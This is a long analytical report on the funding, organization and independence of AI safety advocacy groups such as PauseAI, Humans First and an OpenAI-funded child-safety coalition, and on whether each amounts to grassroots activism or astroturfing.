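PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own funding and its own leader, Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It has three employees, one of whom described its main task in 2026 as getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement.

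PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organizations, and their shared name causes trouble. When a reader of PauseAI's fundraising appeal wondered about giving to PauseAI US instead, the American group's development director replied with an offer to talk. Another commenter said it was strange for one organization to fundraise under the other's post.

Stop AI broke away from PauseAI over tactics, and it has been nearly as hostile to the rest of the AI safety field as to the companies. Police arrested three of its members in February 2025 for blocking OpenAI's doors, and one of its founders joined a hunger strike that September. Transformer reports that, also in February, a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, who chaired the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a murderer.

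ControlAI looks more like a conventional lobbying group. It once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit, but it mostly briefs legislators. Fournes estimates that its budget is roughly ten times PauseAI's.

PauseAI's leaders explain these differences with a scheme from the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents." In this scheme, ControlAI is a reformer because it drafts policy and talks to politicians. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent, organizing ordinary citizens so that politicians notice them. It holds protests to show how many people care, and tries to make the protests look mainstream. The scheme is a rule of thumb, as PauseAI admits, and it gives PauseAI, a group seeking money, a role that nobody else fills.

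### The case for funding it

The appeal imagines a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes most of it, and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting and no voter has written to her about the subject. A better briefing would not help; she needs to hear from constituents who will remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI says that a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with this at the Brussels conference and asked for more public support.

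Part of this has independent support. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't very important to them yet. PauseAI wants to organize this concern before some event makes AI urgent, because it thinks a movement must already exist to take advantage of such an event.

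PauseAI plans to grow by having organizers train other organizers, and it cites sociological research to explain why. People tend to join movements through friends. Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi, found that ties to other participants predicted which applicants went and which dropped out better than strength of belief did. Neither advertising nor a grant can supply such ties, though a grant can pay for the training.

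PauseAI's email tool fits this case less well. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives take letters seriously because each one shows that a voter made the effort to find out whom to write to and what to say. But the tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalized email in under a minute. Once an office realizes how little effort that takes, it will probably discount the emails. Prompted letters were also the original astroturf. PauseAI's senders presumably mean what they send, but their emails will look much like a trade association's.

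There is also evidence that legislators will take some action without a mass movement. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes a year of running ControlAI's work in Canada almost alone. After briefings with more than 135 lawmakers, over 40 parliamentarians publicly backed a statement about AI. Signing a statement is easy, so this doesn't refute PauseAI's case for a mass movement, since its aim is an international treaty that powerful companies would fight. But it suggests that briefings alone achieve more than the Brussels story implies.

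A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, raised a harder case, the US government's recent ban on the AI model Fable, which no visible public constituency had requested. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure, but made the narrower claim that a lasting international pause would need voters' support, because one executive can undo what another did overnight. This argument is better than the original, but it makes PauseAI's contribution harder to measure, since that contribution would show up only after somebody had won the policy.

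The appeal offers donors three yearly budgets:

| Budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two training conferences a year |
| About $1 million | Two new regional organizers, directors for policy, operations and fundraising, seed money for chapters, and a start in Asia |
| About $3.5 million | Five regional organizers, public affairs staff in places such as the UK and EU, the first paid campaigns, and roughly ten times more support for chapters |

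Even the smallest budget is 50 percent larger than PauseAI's past average, which was under $200,000 a year. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, but nobody has tested that. A tenfold increase would mean about $2 million a year. PauseAI has never spent even a quarter of that, so it can't know how well it would cope.

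### What the commenters doubted

Some readers worried that a mass movement would drift from its subject. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. In response, the chapter sticks to extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists.

The London march seems to have been looser. PauseAI organized it with groups concerned about AI's present harms, and its appeal claims that people who came because of those harms "converged" on the demand for a pause at an assembly afterwards. A marcher who attended the assembly disputed this in the comments, saying that each table listed its worries, nobody changed their mind, and the organizers had agreed on the demand before the march. The same marcher, who was considering a donation, complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned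 extinction. The turnout of 300 shows that people will march against the AI companies, but not how many of them came for PauseAI's reasons.

To guard against drift, PauseAI has a license and common positions that let its central team cut off a chapter that changes the message, and important press requests go to its communications director. It also thinks a single clear demand is harder to hijack than general anger about AI. Another commenter, TsviBT, passed on a worse scenario from a private chat, in which companies co-opt the movement and end up more entrenched, or only American developers stop and China takes the lead. TsviBT didn't think this likely enough to outweigh the benefits of a global stop. PauseAI replied that its demand is a treaty binding everyone, and that better organization is the best protection against co-optation. The second point is less reassuring because Piven and Cloward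 found that organizations are the part of a movement that elites co-opt most easily.

One sympathetic reader had not donated because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and PauseAI works in neither. The reader guessed that persuading American politicians was three times as likely to produce a treaty as persuading Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that smaller countries can offer the two powers a way out that neither has to present as surrender. That is possible, but hard for a movement with no organized presence in Asia to bring about.

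The commenter from CeSIA wanted PauseAI to survive but thought it had a reputation problem. FLI's statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and French people favored slowing down in surveys but didn't seem to want to associate with PauseAI. Fournes blamed a lack of reach, since FLI spent $17 million in 2024, but partly conceded the point by saying that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position.

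The angriest exchange concerned PauseAI US. Dave Kasten accused Elmore of repeated personal attacks on him and others in AI safety, and said that both PauseAI organizations had refused to object. He will not give to PauseAI US, or to PauseAI while it shares a name with Elmore's group and, in his view, plays down how closely the two were once linked. PauseAI US's development director defended confronting people who join AI companies, including sales staff and designers, because the group considers such work morally wrong. Another reader looked through Elmore's posts and liked many of them. This reader wanted to fund something that would not soon be "inundated with Anthropic money," and thought Elmore's hostility to the company made PauseAI US a good choice.

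### Why larger funders stayed away

In November 2024 PauseAI US reported that it had received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The rejection was a surprise because the group had won several of the fund's smaller, faster grants, and it left the group with enough money only until the end of the year. Funders seldom explain rejections in public, so accounts of their reasons come mostly from critics and from people who work near the funders.

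The risk to reputation is the easiest to understand, because any volunteer who speaks publicly for a protest network could embarrass its donors. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the podcast host John Sherman to reach the public. It parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the technology's risks.

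Funders may also doubt that public pressure works, or fear that it will backfire. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes colleagues in AI safety who treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that is better not woken. Grace thinks they are wrong and worry far too much about overregulation. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, responds to a related fear that money for partisan groups will turn the other party against AI safety. garrison argues that partisan support for a popular policy makes the politician look better without making the issue look worse. PauseAI needs this defense less because it avoids parties altogether.

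A more awkward reason not to fund protest is to keep access to the AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement behind much AI safety funding has grown too close to these companies to oppose them. Many people in AI safety work at the companies or need their cooperation to study their models. A funder who wants to stay on speaking terms with the companies has an obvious reason not to pay for protests outside their offices. But a funder who thought protest was ineffective would make the same decision, so the absence of grants can't show which reason mattered.

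FLI is the exception. It has campaigned for a pause since before PauseAI existed, so a grant to the protesters added little to the risk it had already taken with its own letter.

Vael Gates writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots advocacy is "arguably" the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates adds that groups short of money develop a scarcity mindset and stop attempting anything ambitious. The article is mostly a list of organizations, and most of them wrote their own entries, which nobody checked independently. Gates also has a stake in the argument, having founded one such group, Humans in Control, in January 2026 and led it until August. The group was also raising money.

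PauseAI's accounts support the claim that grassroots groups get little money, at least in its own case. Whether they get too little depends on what more money would achieve, and an unchecked list isn't enough to establish that. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* partly supports Gates's position by suggesting that the field may not achieve its goals without a broader base.

It is unclear whether PauseAI found the money it needed by October. On November 25, a month after that deadline, Gates still wrote that the field needed funding within weeks.

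### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, any group that protested against the company could expect questions about whether it had encouraged violence. The groups had faced such questions five months earlier, when OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI said then that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and had assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and the AI companies.

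PauseAI US denied that it had worked with Stop AI, but the denial covered only the organization. As Transformer pointed out, PauseAI had organized a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named, and people who ask about violence usually want to know about the person.

PauseAI's appeal for funding came out about two months after the attack on Altman's home but does not mention the attack. It lists association with violence among the ways the movement could fail, and describes only that one as potentially catastrophic. PauseAI promises to disown any group or person who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. It also intends to keep making the moral and strategic case for nonviolence to its own volunteers. This is probably the more useful measure, since a public disavowal comes after the damage.

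PauseAI's openness makes it a real grassroots group, but also makes it riskier to fund than a lobbying firm with ten employees. Anyone can join its chat server, so it will have some members it knows nothing about, and no rule can stop a stranger from reading its website and concluding that violence is justified.

### Does poverty keep a group honest?

PauseAI easily passes the test on hidden sponsors in the case of FLI, since it announced the grant itself. It also passes the test on participation. The volunteers are real, and many have given up a good deal to take part. The small turnout is further evidence, since a sponsor hiring a fake crowd would presumably have hired more than 300 people.

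It is less clear who sets PauseAI's demands. PauseAI called for a pause about two years before it announced FLI's grant, which suggests that the grant didn't prompt the demand. It took the idea from FLI's letter, but anyone could read the letter and Meindertsma chose to act on it, so the shared idea doesn't mean that FLI was secretly behind PauseAI. But because the two already agreed on a pause, the grant doesn't show how PauseAI would behave towards a donor who disagreed with it.

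In their 2026 appeal, da Rui and Fournes write that the pause is only a tool, that they would support a better one if it appeared, and that an organized public would help any serious safety policy. They may well believe this, but it would also appeal to a donor who prefers safety testing to a pause. Walter White was similarly accommodating when he drafted the NAACP's plan for the Garland Fund. If such a donor offered $1 million a year, PauseAI would have to decide whether it was willing to change its slogan.

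PauseAI's chances of survival differ by country. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and would probably carry on if the central organization closed. PauseAI UK had no funds of its own to fall back on after June. The central team hopes to hire a fundraiser so that it is never again "one grant away from closing."

PauseAI's small budget has therefore protected it mainly by keeping donors away, and this protection ends with the first large donation. PauseAI is young and has few possible funders, the conditions under which Francis expected movement capture. The small budget also hasn't put members in charge. Volunteers can shape a chapter's work, but a small executive team maintains the positions they must not contradict and can stop them from using the PauseAI name. There are sensible reasons for this control in a movement that fears both drift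 and violence, but a member who disagrees with the demand can do little except leave.

Paying members would protect PauseAI better than a small budget does. If each paid $100 a year, 3,000 members would cover the $300,000 the central team needs to survive. PauseAI counts thousands of supporters and volunteers, but most have so far given time rather than money.

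## Humans First: a populist group started inside an AI safety nonprofit

PauseAI had volunteers for two years before it announced its grant from the Future of Life Institute. Humans First, an American group that campaigns against the big AI companies, by contrast began with staff from an AI safety nonprofit and a loan. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) incorporated it in January 2026. It presented itself as a nonpartisan movement of everyday people, but by the end of April it was a conservative organization chaired by a Tea Party veteran, and critics on the right were calling it a front for a Facebook billionaire.

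### From CAIS project to conservative group

Humans First grew out of an older organization, much as ControlAI and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund did. A group incubated this way doesn't need a long search for its first donor, but the parent organization picks its first leaders and can set its first demands before it has any members who could object.

CAIS had tried to reach the general public before, when it briefly hired the podcaster John Sherman in May 2025. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, CAIS's two leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, began talking that summer with Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, about a new group. Allen is particularly worried about transhumanism, the belief that technology can overcome the limits of the human condition. He thinks this belief is common among the leaders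 of the AI boom and threatens society. He also thinks it should especially concern Christians, because it puts human inventions above God's creation. By May 2025, he had summed up his position as "Humans First". He did not share CAIS's fear that AI would destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings could be the basis of a social movement.

In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization in California. CAIS staff were asking around for someone to lead the group's conservative half. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested Amy Kremer, who had met Allen in December. Kremer had organized some of the first Tea Party protests and several pro-Trump groups. She also helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she took no part in the attack.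 Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led the group's left-wing half.

Humans First launched publicly in March with a tour of town halls. Spitfire News, which attended one in New York, counted nine that month, four of them in Florida in the first week. The group supported a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account. When the speaker of the state house refused to hold a vote, Kremer led a delegation to his office. The group also asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from their largest investors.

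The alliance of left and right lasted about a month. In April Humans First announced that it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives" and that Kremer was its chair. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the two sides spoke and worked too differently. In Transformer's view, accusations that effective altruists were astroturfing the group also played a significant part. The accusations came from people with influence over Trump, who has a record of distrusting groups friendly with Democrats. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan. McCoy helped turn the left-wing half into a separate organization and then left too.

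### The loan

CAIS gave Humans First a startup loan, which NBC reported the group was to repay from the donations of people who cared about safe AI. When Transformer asked in the summer, Kremer said the group had not repaid any of it yet, but she would not say how much it owed. Humans First did not answer when asked whether it had other funders.

Critics trace the money back to Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, which gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer, which Moskovitz's money also supports. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years and that Humans First had never taken money from him. But early 2024 was only about two years before the loan. The claim about Humans First may be literally true, but a grant that covered CAIS's research would have left CAIS more of its other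 money to lend.

A loan can give a lender as much influence as a grant gives a funder. CAIS can ask Humans First for repayment, wait, or forgive the debt, which would turn the loan into a gift. A group that can't repay has reason to stay on good terms with its lender. But Humans First could end the relationship completely by repaying the loan, which a group that has spent a grant cannot do.

### Ninety people in New Orleans

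In the month that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated Humans First, FLI was assembling a much larger alliance. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans Marriott without knowing who else would be there, according to a Verge report whose opening appears in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The Verge dates the meeting to early January, but FLI's event page, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives January 26 to 28.

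Several participants told The Verge that the invitations came from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of FLI. The participants included staff of the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. FLI's list also names at least a dozen of its own people and several from other AI safety groups, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Two future organizers of Humans First are listed under other employers: Joe Allen as an editor at *War Room*, and Jeremy Ornstein, who helped organize the New York town hall in March, as CAIS's "Movement Strategy."

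The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published on March 4. According to FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the text was written at several workshops and ratified at a final session in New Orleans. FLI wrote the preamble, which was published word for word and warns of a "race to replace" human beings. FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, used the same phrase in his opening talk, according to Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, an account by a participating interfaith group. Others had some say in the rest. AIChief, summarizing The Verge's interviews, reports that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting although she could not attend. She had found that FLI's ideas closely matched rules her union had already written for AI in schools.

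The 33 principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range from labels on chatbots to criminal penalties for executives whose products cause certain serious harms. One would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Bannon signed the declaration, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama. It now lists 908 individuals and 313 organizations.

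Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta is on FLI's list of participants. Attack of the Fanboy reports that FLI's leaders deliberately organized the event differently from earlier ones. The reason may have been that one of the declaration's principles would deny AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them, which would have made it awkward to let them help write it. Their absence also made it harder to dismiss the text as a smokescreen for the industry, a charge that critics had made against CAIS and similar groups. People from the industry could still sign the declaration, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI work, did.

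FLI therefore chose the guests, wrote the opening and promoted the result, alongside an advertising campaign of up to $8 million. But FLI did not create the organizations that signed. A teachers' union, for example, has its own members and dues and can refuse to sign. The AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement, in which it asked for stronger bargaining rights and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

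The public petition is less clear about its origins. The campaigning organization Ekō, whose director was in New Orleans, ran it at the drafters' request and had collected 340,000 of a targeted million signatures. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) credits the text to a group of experts, artists, parents, workers and faith leaders, and names FLI only in the links at the bottom. Signers can read what they are supporting, but someone in a hurry would not learn that a large AI safety organization had started it.

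### Checking the astroturf charge

The longest attack on Humans First is The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, also advises Innovation Council Action on policy. Transformer counts him among the "accelerationists," who want as few restrictions on AI as possible. His role and views are a reason to check his claims, several of which hold up.

| The Dossier's claim | What other evidence shows |
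|---|---|
| Two CAIS employees incorporated Humans First in California | Correct. Transformer names the same two people. |
| CAIS has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving | About right. Transformer gives more than $10.5 million up to early 2024. |
| The founders did not advertise their connection to CAIS | Largely right, but an organizer told Spitfire News about CAIS when its reporter asked. |
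| The founders set up a companion lobbying organization two months later | Plausible and lawful. CAIS has a lobbying arm of its own. |
| Allen became a co-founder in collaboration with FLI | Doubtful. Allen was already discussing the group with CAIS in the summer of 2025. |
| Everyday people were largely absent | Wrong about the events. More than fifty people came to the New York town hall. |
| The real aim is to censor AI systems | Unsupported. The group has campaigned on children's accounts, testing and data centers. |

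The Dossier bases the claim about absent members on the group's Instagram account, which it says showed almost only staff of organizations aligned with effective altruism. Spitfire News looked at the group's accounts in March and found its Trump supporters throughout them. Neither observation measures membership, since a new group's first posts usually show whoever runs it.

The censorship charge has spread furthest. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI, calling Humans First "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language." The same phrase appears in The Dossier. Spitfire News raised a more specific worry, that under the Florida bill a chatbot company might have to check everyone's identity documents to know which users are children. Nearly everyone at the New York meeting said they were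 concerned about mass surveillance, but the organizers were recommending a law that could require more of it.

Some of the accusations were careless. Logan Dobson, who works for the political consulting firm Targeted Victory, said, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated.

Kremer responded that she was not for sale, that she had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months earlier, and that her critics were the ones who had taken money from big AI companies. She also said that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. It became a separate legal entity in January, but legal separation doesn't prevent a group's founders from still working for the parent organization and choosing the group's leaders. CAIS staff were still looking for a conservative leader when Steinhauser suggested Kremer.

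### Applying the four tests

When Spitfire News asked Humans First about its sponsor, an organizer acknowledged that CAIS had incubated the group and said it had since become independent. This is better than what Wal-Mart's group did, but the reporter had to ask. The main request that evening was that politicians refuse money from AI companies and their big investors. A group making that request should tell its audience where its own money comes from without being asked, especially when its parent's largest known donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

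The local partners knew even less about Humans First. On July 18 Renee Spaziani helped lead a protest, co-hosted by the group, against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. She learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Most of the protesters whom Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First except its name. By then some news coverage no longer connected the group to the AI safety nonprofit. E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* and the Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* both call Kremer the group's founder.

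Humans First could have disclosed its origins in one sentence. On *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a later petition fronted by popular video creators, Team Human tells people beside the sign-up button that CAIS will deliver their signatures to lawmakers. Vael Gates's group, Humans in Control, named its founder and its ultimate goal in its announcement.

It is harder to say who sets the demands. CAIS employees founded the group and hired for it, so they probably had a large say at first. Even then, the group's pledge against AI money covered Anthropic, which was awkward for Moskovitz. Since April the demands have looked more like Kremer's. She hired six advisers and staff, many of them from Trump's campaigns, and moved the group towards stopping data centers, which is far from CAIS's work on catastrophic risk. This suggests that CAIS no longer sets the demands, but it doesn't show that supporters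 do. Local groups could sign up to hold a protest, but this gave them no vote on what Humans First asks for in Washington.

The participants clearly came by choice. More than 30 people stood in wildfire smoke and heavy rain in Kenilworth, one of them in a wheelchair with an oxygen tank. They were Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. At a smaller protest in Charles Town, West Virginia, the Lexington Institute's writer, who was hostile to the campaign, counted 12 to 15 people, nearly all of them elderly. One chanted against "GOP data centers." That suggests nobody had vetted the crowd more than it supports the writer's view that Humans First isn't really conservative.

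Humans First might not survive if CAIS called in its loan. In May, Kremer was still trying to raise money. The protests would probably continue, though, because Spaziani's neighbors were already going to council meetings about the data center before they began working with Humans First.

By these tests, Humans First was close to a front group in its first weeks. It had willing participants but named its sponsor only when asked. Since April it has looked more like a small professional advocacy group with an undisclosed debt. "Grassroots" describes the people at its protests better than the organization itself.

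### Organizing a view that people already hold

CAIS and FLI did not have to invent public worry about AI. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In FLI's own survey, 80 percent wanted humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10 percent wanted fast, lightly regulated AI. That survey is weaker evidence because FLI wrote the pairs of opposing statements that respondents chose between. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* cites a poll in which only 14 percent would support a data center in their community for a big technology firm's AI projects.

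The Dossier concedes that Bannon and Beck already held their views. The organizers of the declaration "didn't build these views," Schachtel writes. "They harvested them." The union federation behind the Medicare campaign did much the same, as do the commercial consultants Walker studied. Finding people who already agree is ordinary organizing. It becomes deceptive when the organizer hides who is doing it, or presents people's support for one demand to politicians as support for another.

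AI safety faces the second danger because the experts and the public worry about different things. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites research by the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group with a marketing background, that found people rank extinction last among their possible concerns about AI. The same newspaper reports that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on persuading elite institutions. When safety groups turned to the public, they needed allies who cared more about jobs, children or nearby construction.

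People in the field disagree about whether to seek such allies. McCoy, while still at Humans First, told Transformer that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest. McCoy sees lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of the problem that safety researchers describe, a few billionaires and executives gaining great, unchecked power. Congress will pass some AI legislation in any case, and the constituencies that organize will shape it. Sherman agrees that the movement should take "side roads" through whatever worries people now.

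The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a clumsy mass movement could damage what Leicht sees as the field's best assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. A movement that tries to address everyone's complaints may also drop the one that started it. Measures that attract supporters, such as a moratorium on data centers, aren't necessarily good policy.

Humans First supplies evidence for both sides. In May it organized a letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asking the president to have the most powerful AI systems tested and approved before release. Safety researchers want something close to this, and CAIS could hardly have reached the signatories under its own name. Trump later signed a weaker oversight order, which Kremer claimed as a win. The letter may have helped, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House was already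 considering stronger rules.

The summer campaign fits Leicht's warning better. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported rallies in at least 13 places in five states a month before the July 18 protest. The final count was 142 protests in 42 states. Humans First had invited local groups to register their own events, so existing anger about data centers accounts for much of that growth. A ban on new data centers might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but it would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

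Francis described funders who drew a movement away from its own priorities. Humans First seems instead to have moved away from its funder's priorities, since CAIS paid to start a group about AI safety and the group found a more popular subject. Kremer still makes the broader case for AI safety to members of Congress, and was meeting with them as late as July 22. In the summer she was planning to train local organizers and to run a national bus tour about data centers in September, similar to those of the Tea Party Express.

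## Hidden company money: the child-safety coalition funded by OpenAI

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, a California political committee funded only by OpenAI, emailed child-safety groups inviting them to join but didn't mention the company. Humans First, by contrast, acknowledged its parent organization when a reporter asked. OpenAI also had more at stake than most AI safety donors do. The coalition was campaigning for rules on children's use of chatbots while several families were suing OpenAI over harm to their children.

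### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have required companies to make companion chatbots safe before offering them to minors. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored the bill. The group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry campaign. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill.

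Jim Steyer, the nonprofit's founder, then filed a ballot initiative to put similar protections to voters. OpenAI filed a competing one. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had agreed on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which the nonprofit had written. It would require companies to determine which users were children, give parents more control, and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or acting out romances with them. It would also ban advertising aimed at children and require yearly independent audits.

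Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that the partnership greatly appealed to the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes criticism from other child-safety groups. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a letter in March asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT, so the company had an interest in such a limit.

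Some reporters suspected another motive. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. This is a conflict of interest but weak evidence of motive, because Common Sense Media, which has no apparent stake in that company, wrote the measure, including its age checks.

By the time of the March letter, Common Sense Media had met with the critics and the partners had put the measure on hold. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the critics objected to both the process and the text, and preferred to have the legislature write the rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media also turned to the legislature, and the coalition became part of OpenAI's effort there.

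### What the partners were told

On April 1, 2026, Emily Shugerman revealed in the *San Francisco Standard* how the coalition had recruited its members. The fullest summary of her report is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), on the blog of a company that sells privacy software. Three OpenAI lawyers had formed the committee on January 8, the day before Common Sense Media announced the deal.

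In February the committee's public relations firms emailed child-safety groups about an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense." Common Sense did sponsor the ballot measure, but OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer. In March the firms instead asked groups to endorse a list of "core policy principles for AI child safety," and this request didn't mention OpenAI at all. The coalition launched on March 17 with a website that didn't mention OpenAI on its homepage or membership page.

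Two of the 14 organizations listed as members withdrew after learning that OpenAI was funding the coalition. A third found out when the *Standard* called. Some of the other 11 may have known about the funding and not minded. One nonprofit leader, whom the *Standard* did not name, stopped short of accusing the organizers of lying but called their emails "pretty misleading."

Josh Golin, the director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join the coalition after discovering its connection to OpenAI. Wilkins quotes him in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* as wanting parents, advocates and health professionals to decide the rules instead of the company. Golin still supported the cause after rejecting its sponsor, much like the students who learned who was behind the wetlands coalition.

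The emails also claimed that the coalition was working with members of the state Assembly. Those legislators' offices told the *Standard* they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to it. So the organizers gave potential members an exaggerated idea of the coalition's political support and an incomplete account of its funding.

OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions about the coalition, but its involvement was public elsewhere. Common Sense Media had put OpenAI's name in the headline of its January announcement, and a local television station, NBC Bay Area, reported on the company's role. But the station's story, as summarized in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, described OpenAI as "joining forces" with the coalition. A viewer would have assumed that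 the coalition already existed and that OpenAI was one of many members.

### Why legal disclosure did not prevent the deception

OpenAI did disclose its sponsorship of the committee to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form Ann O'Leary signed for the company on January 22, gives the committee's formal name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI." The form also lists the owners of OpenAI's operating company and names Microsoft as a member of the business that owns 99 percent of it.

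But the director of a small nonprofit who receives an email about protecting children has no reason to search campaign finance records. On the website, the organizers left out the part of the committee's name that identified the sponsor. They had to include fine print on the flyer while promoting a ballot measure. The fine print probably disappeared in March because a list of policy principles is not a ballot measure, even if the same people are promoting it with the same money.

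Campaign disclosure also serves mainly to inform voters, and the coalition's immediate audience was other organizations. A list of 14 children's groups suggests to a legislator that each group has considered the proposal and supports it. The endorsements mean less if some of the groups didn't know that the company facing regulation had organized the coalition. The state could have had an accurate filing the whole time without the legislator or the groups knowing about the company's role.

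Naming OpenAI in the first line of each email would have solved most of the problem. The coalition would also have had fewer members, as the withdrawals show, and that may be why nobody named it.

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the *Standard* that the coalition met the "classic definition of astroturfing." The four tests support his description. The state and some reporters knew who the sponsor was, but several of the coalition's own partners did not. OpenAI's lawyers created the committee, and its consultants gave groups a finished list of principles to endorse, so members appear to have had little say in the demands. The organizations were real and joined by choice, but at least three did so without knowing who was paying. Without OpenAI, the coalition would have had no income, though its members could have continued their own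 work.

The *Standard* found the principles vague but fairly uncontroversial. Vague principles suited OpenAI because a group could endorse them without accepting the limits on lawsuits that had divided child-safety advocates. The company could then cite the endorsement to support its preferred bill, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

### The law that passed

The bill that succeeded was Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. According to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, it passed with overwhelming support from both parties. One of its three authors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had also written the bill that Newsom vetoed.

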